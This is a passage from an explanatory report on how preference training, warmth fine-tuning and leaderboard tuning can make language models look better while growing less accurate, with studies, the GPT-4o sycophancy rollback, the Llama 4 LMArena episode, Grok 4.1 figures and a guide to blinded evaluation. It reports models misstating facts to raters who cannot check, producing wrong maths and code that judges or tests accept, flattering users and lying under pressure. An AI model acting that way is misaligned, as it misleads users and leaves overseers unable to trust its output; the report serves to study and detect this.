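A shopper who bought nothing scored 0 for benefit, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. The negative average means people advised by the first version would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Yet right after the conversation, they were as satisfied as the others. In one example, the first version stated that two products had 8K resolution when none did.

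This result answers part of the criticism of Wen and colleagues, because the model had all the facts and still learned to misstate them when the rater could not check. But the human study compared two trained models, so it doesn't show how people would have responded to the model before training. The evidence for a change during training comes from simulated shoppers, whose satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell. The study measured satisfaction and purchases, whereas Wen and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct.

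*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the language of chatbots. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping task, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became much more common. The increases were smaller in a test of political neutrality, where vague "weasel words", for example, rose by about 10%.

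But preference training does not always make a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how much a model changed people's attitudes after each stage of its training. Training the model to imitate persuasive texts increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further preference training added nothing (−0.01), though with about 320 people in that comparison, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.2. It also measured attitudes, which don't have right answers as exam questions do.

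### When the evaluator has all the information

A reward can go wrong even when the judge isn't missing information, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult maths problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge received the whole question and the whole solution, and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

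Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising, as the model began to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. Training the model on an answer key instead of the judge's verdicts gave a peak of 77.3%. Adding a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided, raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline.

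So a model can really improve early in a training run and later only appear to improve. The researchers could identify the peak because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see only the rising reward and have no obvious reason to stop training. The judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept the same wrong solutions. But people who judge a more capable model's work are in a similar position, even if they have every document they need.

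*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested a more extreme reward, which depended only on how far a model changed another AI model's beliefs. In one test, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would choose such a reward on purpose, but a rating by someone who can't check the answer is close to one.

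### How common are rewards that miss wrong answers?

The best figures on this come from programming, where researchers can run the code to check it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests, and compared each with a known correct solution. In 19.4% of the comparisons, the two behaved differently in a situation the task description covered. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. In two other collections, the shares of wrong solutions were 5.4% and 2.3%.

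These rewards are far better than those in the QuALITY experiment, since most of the solutions they rewarded were apparently right. But the figures describe solutions that models happened to write, and training can push a model towards exploiting gaps in the tests. When the researchers had a model try to pass the tests with wrong code, it succeeded in a single attempt on 23 of 100 tasks in one benchmark and 9 of 112 in another. Whether a model learns to exploit such gaps in ordinary training depends on how often it comes across them by chance and how much easier they are to exploit than the task is to solve.

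There don't seem to be comparable figures for written answers. Much depends on who gives the feedback. Wen and colleagues note that public votes on chatbots often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on each comparison. A company that pays annotators can give them more time, the relevant documents and a search engine. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has already created incentives to mislead in real products, but they consider the effect of training on paid annotators' feedback unproven.

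## Does training a model's tone leave its errors unchanged?

Developers can also train a model's tone directly, by showing it examples of the style they want. This training can change the model's accuracy too, because the same network produces both the tone and the content of an answer. In the main experiment on this question, friendlier models made more errors, though a later experiment casts doubt on whether the friendliness was the cause.

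### Five models trained to be warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to add empathy, reassurance and informal language but keep every fact. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and Llama-8b on the rewritten replies ("32b" means 32 billion parameters). The fine-tuned models sounded warmer, both by an automatic score and according to human raters.

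The researchers tested each model before and after this training on four sets of questions with answer keys. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA covers medicine, and a fourth set covers conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They used 500 questions from each of the first three sets and all 125 from the fourth. The models answered in free text, as a chatbot would, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

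The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
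|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise for plain questions was 7.4 points, so that range seems to describe the worse cases.

Warm models agreed with mistaken users more often, but this explains only part of the 11-point increase in errors when users stated false beliefs. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals even when the user suggested no answer, averaged over all kinds of personal remark. The false belief therefore added 3.4 points.

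Some of the warm answers were vague as well as wrong. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral-Small suggested exploring "this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that many people believe he escaped.

### What the controls rule out

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies were wrong slightly more often. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found an error rate 7.0 points higher in warm replies, so length explains very little of the rise.

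Fine-tuning can also damage a model regardless of what it teaches. To check for this, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style (concise, direct and free of emotion) and fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't necessarily make the models much worse.

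This control has two weaknesses. The cold GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate than the warm one, so its training was gentler. More importantly, cold training can itself change accuracy. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, so conciseness or directness may help. The comparison shows that style matters, but the researchers would have needed a version trained on the original replies to measure how much of the damage came from warmth.

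To test whether the trade-off depends on fine-tuning, they also tried asking for warmth through a standing instruction alone. The results were weaker and less consistent. Qwen-32b became 4 points less accurate on plain questions and 9 points less accurate when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b became 4 points more accurate on plain questions. Its accuracy fell by more than 3 points only when a user who stated a false belief was also sad or angry.

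Leaving out refusals could have inflated the effect. The researchers excluded them from the error rates for three of the four tests, and the original Llama models declined far more medical questions than the warm ones (633 against 50 for Llama-70b). If those questions were hard, attempting them would have raised the warm models' error rates. This can't explain the largest losses, however, because the warm versions of Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small declined slightly more medical questions than the originals.

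The researchers also compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed some in which GPT-4o had softened a fact. They also told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, which is closer to agreement than friendly phrasing is. A developer who trained a model only to use contractions and say "we" might see a smaller effect.

### Standard tests barely changed

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, the exam questions described earlier, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Developers commonly use both to check a model's general ability. The table compares these results with those from the conversational tests, using the preprint's figures for each model.

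| Change after warmth training (percentage points correct) | MMLU | GSM8K | Conversation, question alone | Conversation, sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | −8.6 | −1.9 | −0.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.0 | −2.7 | −15.1 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | +1.2 | +0.1 | −9.7 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70b | −0.1 | −0.4 | −4.8 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.8 | −4.1 | −6.9 |

Only the smallest model, Llama-8b, scored much differently on either standard test, MMLU or GSM8K. A developer who checked the other four models with those tests could have reported in good faith that the new tone had left their ability almost unchanged, even though their accuracy on plain questions in conversation had fallen by 4 to 15 points.

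The models with the biggest problem couldn't be identified from their scores on the standard tests. Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on plain questions, but its MMLU score did not change. Llama-8b's MMLU score fell the most, yet it lost almost no accuracy on plain questions, though it did much worse when the user was sad and mistaken.

It isn't clear why the two kinds of test gave different results. A model taking MMLU only picks one of four options, which leaves little room for a warm manner to affect the answer. But GSM8K requires written reasoning, and scores on it hardly changed either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth training changes how models weigh accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation. They did not ask the same questions in both formats, so the difference could also come from the subject matter or from the more random sampling they used for the conversational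 answers.

The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, warns in its announcement of the study that safety standards focus on capabilities and high-risk uses and might overlook harmless-looking changes in "personality". The results support that concern for this kind of fine-tuning. They also suggest the simple precaution of repeating the accuracy tests in the way people will use the model, including with users who are upset or mistaken.

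### Warmth, or any fine-tuning?

The main published criticism, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), adds the missing control. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

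They then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of datasets that resemble the tests, and gave these examples warm replies too. The table shows results averaged over the three models.

| Share correct or honest | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm replies, data matched to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 76% |
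| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 64% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 35% |

On the three tests of knowledge, training on the original replies lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the long, varied conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests. When they matched the training data to the tests, most of the loss disappeared, even with warm replies.

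This seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself causes errors, but it doesn't settle the question. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and trained them on about ten times as many conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on much larger models. Both findings could be correct if this kind of training harms small models whatever the tone, but makes larger models less accurate only when the replies are warm. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the larger models on the original replies.

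The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, so they did not measure the free-text errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Their sycophancy test couldn't show much deterioration either, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before training. Training on data that resembles a test can also raise the score on that test, which may have hidden some of the harm from warmth in the last column.

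The bottom row of the table also fits poorly with the paper's title. MASK measures how often a model avoids contradicting what it otherwise gives as true when a prompt pressures it to do so. With the matched data, warm replies lowered this score in all three models, to an average of 35%. When Shi and colleagues instead varied the tone by subject, for example direct for maths and warm for emotional support, the average was 52%. So using a warm tone everywhere seems to have done some harm, even where factual recall held up.

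Shi and colleagues' results on emotion give Ibrahim and colleagues less support. Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions lowered the original Llama model's TriviaQA score by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. For DeepSeek, the original model's score fell by 4 points and the warm version's by 1. The warm models in this comparison had been trained on the matched data, so better training data may also protect against the effect of a sad user.

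Other work suggests that developers can separate a friendly manner from excessive agreement. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made models warmer and safer but modestly lowered their MMLU scores. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters and found that, in nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. For most models, though, playing a character reduced sycophancy compared with playing none.

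The dispute matters more for fixing the problem than for evaluation. Better training data and a cooler tone are different remedies, but in both experiments, developers who thought they were changing only the style would have released a less accurate model.

### Do people believe the warmer answers?

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how warm the replies sounded and how often they were wrong. They did not ask anyone whether the answers seemed correct, so their experiment alone can't show that warmer models seem more accurate. Evidence of how tone affects belief has to come from other research, such as the experiments in which people trusted a conversational chatbot more but were less easily misled by a polite one.

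If the new tone made people even slightly more likely to believe answers, that would be enough to hide the loss of accuracy. Across the five models, average accuracy on plain questions fell from 81% to 75%. If people accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the new tone had no effect on them, the share of answers they accept would drop from 81% to 77%. If the tone made them about four points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, that share would return to 81%, and the loss would not show in users' reactions.

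### Training for persuasion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured people's opinions and the accuracy of a model's claims in the same conversations. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

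A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

The researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The other was to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, and use it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training.

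| Change made | Effect on opinions (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The fine-tuning did neither, so trying to train a model to persuade does not always reduce its accuracy. The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was training the model to persuade.

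Instructions had a similar effect. The most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to present many facts and evidence. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims, of which 78% were accurate, with other instructions. Participants therefore received roughly ten false claims per conversation instead of about two, but also about twice as many true ones.

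The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no clear link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, offers a possible explanation: as models make more claims, they may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones.

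Similarly, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This fits the earlier finding that people believe longer explanations more even when the extra text doesn't help them judge the answer.

If models lose accuracy because they run out of facts, those with more knowledge should lose less. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and 95.7% of its claims were rated accurate. The 2026 study used only one model, but it suggests the trade-off may be weaker in newer models.

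Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so none of this shows people accepting wrong answers as correct. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to showing that. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it less able to promote conspiracy theories, but the model still increased people's belief in them somewhat. It did so by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which a fact-checker could miss by checking each claim separately.

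## What happened when released models were tuned for votes and ratings?

In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each presented a language model that had done well with the people who tried it. Within days, OpenAI withdrew its model because it flattered users, and Meta was criticized for advertising a high score on a public leaderboard when a version it had not released had earned that score.

Both companies tuned a model for people's approval, and both models' behaviour visibly changed. But neither company seems to have published error rates for the two versions on the same questions, so outsiders can't tell whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

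### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. Since May 2024, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately and then combined them.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

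The table shows what the company knew before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
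| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | None |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not flag it. They were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

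The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

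OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or hallucination (inventing facts) as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on their feedback.

By OpenAI's own account, it rewarded approval and the model became more sycophantic. It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an "early assessment", and published no comparison of the model with and without that signal. It had also used this kind of feedback in training before.

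The effect on accuracy is unknown. The good results in maths and coding suggest the model had not become much worse at either, but OpenAI gave no figures. Standard tests can also miss errors that appear in conversation, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warmer models.

User feedback also helped expose the problem and persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update, only days after users had favoured it in a trial. The feedback may have differed from the trial because a thumbs-up records a reaction to a single reply, while someone who uses the model for a weekend can notice that it praises everything. Such flattery is also easier to notice than a wrong date or a faulty line of code.

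### How people rate sycophantic answers

OpenAI did not publish the results of its user trial, but independent experiments have tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 Americans.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply, which sided with the poster, or a rewritten reply that agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

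The table shows how the ratings of people who got sycophantic replies differed from those of the other participants. It leaves out one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, where the results were similar.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the system's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
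| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

"Trust in the system's ability" combines ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the system seemed, so it is the closest of these measures to perceived accuracy. If we treat the forum's verdicts on the imagined disputes as roughly correct, people trusted a system's ability more when it gave the wrong answer. But a forum's moral judgement is not a fact like a date, and there was no independent verdict on people's own conflicts.

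The study also compared two extremes. According to its preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one chatbot in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them, rather than liking one that agreed with them. The study didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

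Tone mattered much less than agreement. The researchers rewrote some replies to sound like a close friend and others to sound like a machine, but the difference in tone had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of the reply or judged the dispute. So making a sycophantic model sound more neutral would probably not remove the effect of its agreement.

Participants also rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work. In the experiment that measured this, sycophantic replies had more influence on people who considered their adviser more objective.

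GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update, since the replies in these experiments came from a version dated November 2024. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models from several companies 2,000 posts of this kind, in all of which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models' replies supported the poster in 51% of cases on average. Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o may have reduced its sycophancy but probably did not eliminate it.

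### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies reward models. A model that scores 100 points more than another should win about 64% of their contests, and one that scores 10 points more should win about 51%.

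On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick in second place. The sentence that gave the score attributed it to "an experimental chat version" but did not explain how that version differed from the downloadable one.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) followed what happened to the rankings over the next week.

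| Version of Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Experimental chat version | 2nd |
| Experimental chat version, with a statistical correction for length and formatting | 5th |
| Released version, on 12 April | 32nd |

Users had already noticed that the model they downloaded was worse than they expected from its rank. On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the requests, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules and added the released version to the ranking.

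Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and that the one on LMArena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He said people were reporting uneven quality because other companies' services were still being adjusted to run the new models.

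In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he also said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

The 30-place gap exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models on the leaderboard had almost the same score. The Decoder also notes that an older model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But voters clearly preferred the experimental version. Length and formatting seem to explain only part of its appeal, since it still ranked fifth after the correction for them.

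None of this shows which version was more accurate. The released version did fairly well on standard tests run by outsiders. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a combined index of seven tests. But outsiders couldn't download the experimental version to run the same tests on it.

Some evidence suggests that LMArena's voters overlook mistakes. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. If every vote had picked a winner, coin tosses would have produced about 50% disagreement, so by this measure the votes contained almost no information about quality. But Surge AI has a reason to criticise public voting, because it sells evaluations by its own trained reviewers, and those reviewers could also be wrong.

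### Picking the best of many private versions

A company can also raise its score without training a model for votes, by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million LMArena contests and found that some companies had privately tested versions under invented names. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested 10. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they did not release.

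Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical, because every score is partly luck. The researchers tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

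LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies was within the expected statistical noise. This is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. If the margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, estimates a smaller gain in *Our response*, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because scores become more precise as votes accumulate. Arena adds that the gain from luck fades once the released model collects new votes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes.

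Singh and colleagues suggest the gain could be much larger, but their simulation is weak evidence for its size. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ.

The more important disagreement is about differences that are not luck. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model. But "better" here means that voters prefer it. If a company's 27 versions are equally accurate and differ only in how appealing their answers are, private testing will identify the most appealing one. New votes will then confirm its score, even after a correction for luck, because voters do prefer it.

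Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on LMArena data helps. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and measured how often its answers beat another model's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests like those on LMArena. The model won 23.5% of the time with no LMArena data and 49.9% when LMArena data made up 70% of the mixture, but it improved little on other tasks. This suggests that a model can become much better at one kind of contest without becoming much better in general. An AI model judged the contests, so, as Arena points out, the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted.

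Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that LMArena seemed to show their model to voters less often than rival models. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It confirmed it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before the release. The researchers did not have the private versions' final scores, so it isn't known whether Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it beat the other 26.

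### Grok 4.1

More of the information missing in these cases is available for Grok 4.1, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2025. heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate* reports that its training concentrated on style, personality and helpfulness. In an unannounced two-week trial, users preferred it to the previous model in about 65% of comparisons. xAI also reported that Grok 4.1 ranked first on LMArena with extended reasoning and second without it, while Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

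But xAI also published measurements of less flattering properties, including how often the model lies. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as knowingly making false statements that are meant to be believed. xAI measured this with MASK, the test of honesty under pressure that Shi and colleagues also used. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* gives Grok 4.1's sycophancy scores.

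| Lower is better | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Rate of lying under pressure | 0.43 | 0.46 to 0.49 |

Grok 4.1's sycophancy rate roughly tripled, and it lied slightly more often under pressure, even though xAI had trained it to be honest. But xAI also reported that hallucinations had fallen by 65%, so the model may have become more accurate on ordinary factual questions while becoming more likely to agree with a mistaken user. Someone who saw only the 65% preference or the first place on LMArena could not have known about either change.

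These figures don't show how much of Grok 4.1's popularity came from better answers. The preferences came from users' conversations and the other measurements came from separate tests, so we can't tell how often people chose Grok 4.1 when it was wrong and its predecessor was right.

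## How can a real gain be told from an apparent one when the right answers are known?

To tell a real gain from an apparent one, an evaluator has to measure how often each version of a system is right and how often people believe it, using the same answers for both measurements. This test is simple with an answer key, but it can need far more questions than people expect.

### A blinded test of two versions

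The human evaluation by Wen and colleagues is a good model for such a test, whatever the problems with how they trained their models. It has five steps:

1. Fix the answer key and the grading rule before anyone sees the outputs.
2. Give both versions the same questions.
3. Ask people whether each output is correct, without telling them which version wrote it.
4. Show each person a question only once.
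5. Report accuracy, approval and false acceptance together.

The grading rule can matter as much as the answer key. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutoring, scored 2,250 dialogues both by strict matching and with an AI judge. The judge's success rate was 39 percentage points higher, because it passed 949 dialogues that strict matching had failed and failed only 67 that strict matching had passed. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the outputs could make a loss look like a gain. If an AI model does the grading, it should see only the final answer where possible, because confident wording might sway it as it sways reward models.

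An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that small rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing, can change a reply even with random sampling turned off. They cite research in which this alone moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. The old version is therefore worth running twice to see how much its results differ.

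The test should hide each version's name but not its style, because the effect of the style is part of what the test measures. People who see many outputs from both versions might still learn to recognise one of them. Showing each person only one version avoids this, but it makes differences between people matter more, because an unusually trusting person then raises the acceptance rate of one version instead of both.

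Each person should judge only one answer to each question, because judging one may help them judge the next. Side-by-side comparisons have the same problem. They also measure which answer people prefer, but the evaluator needs to know whether people would believe an answer they saw on its own.

Here is an invented result for 2,000 questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
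| **Old version right** | 1,320 | 80 |
| **Old version wrong** | 120 | 480 |

The old version got 1,400 questions right (70%) and the new one 1,440 (72%).

### Comparing the same mistakes

Fixing obvious mistakes can raise the false acceptance rate by itself. Suppose people accepted only 20% of the 120 mistakes that the new version fixed, and 45% of all other mistakes, whichever version made them. The old version's false acceptance rate is then 40% (240 of 600 wrong answers) and the new version's is 45% (252 of 560). On the 480 questions that both versions got wrong, the rate is 45% for both, so comparing only those questions removes the misleading increase.

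This comparison leaves out the 80 new mistakes, which could be unusually convincing, so an evaluator should also report how many wrong answers people accept per 100 outputs (12 before and 12.6 after in this example), since that is what users experience. On open-ended questions, two versions can also be wrong in different ways. If one version dates an event a year too late and the other a century too late, people will probably catch the second mistake more often, whatever the style. The fairest comparison uses questions where both versions gave the same wrong answer.

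Two versions of an accurate model share few mistakes, and human judgement takes a lot of time. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of it. To use that time well, they chose 200 questions per dataset that both versions got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 that only one got right, rather than picking all 250 purely at random. They then weighted the results to match how often each case occurred.

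### How many questions the test needs

Two choices determine how many answers a test needs. The significance level is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, usually 80%. When each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

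where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

For a rise in false acceptance from 40% to 65%, the formula gives 62 wrong answers per version. For a rise in accuracy from 70% to 72%, it gives about 8,080 questions per version, or 130 times as many. Almost all the difference comes from the formula's denominator, which is the square of the change.

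If both versions get about a quarter of the questions wrong, as in the example, an evaluator needs about 260 questions to collect 62 shared mistakes. A test of that size can show that people have become much more willing to accept wrong answers, but it measures the change in accuracy only to within about 8 percentage points. With an answer key, a computer can measure accuracy by grading thousands of answers, and people need to judge only a sample of them.

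The figure of 62 is right only if the verdicts are independent, and they probably are not when a few people give many verdicts each. If each person judges ten answers, all from one version, and the correlation between verdicts by the same person is 0.1, the number needed nearly doubles, to about 118.

### Showing that accuracy did not change

Finding no significant change in accuracy does not show that accuracy stayed the same, and smaller tests are more likely to miss a real change. Suppose each version answers 250 separate questions, and accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. The drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a developer could truthfully report "no significant change". But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 2.

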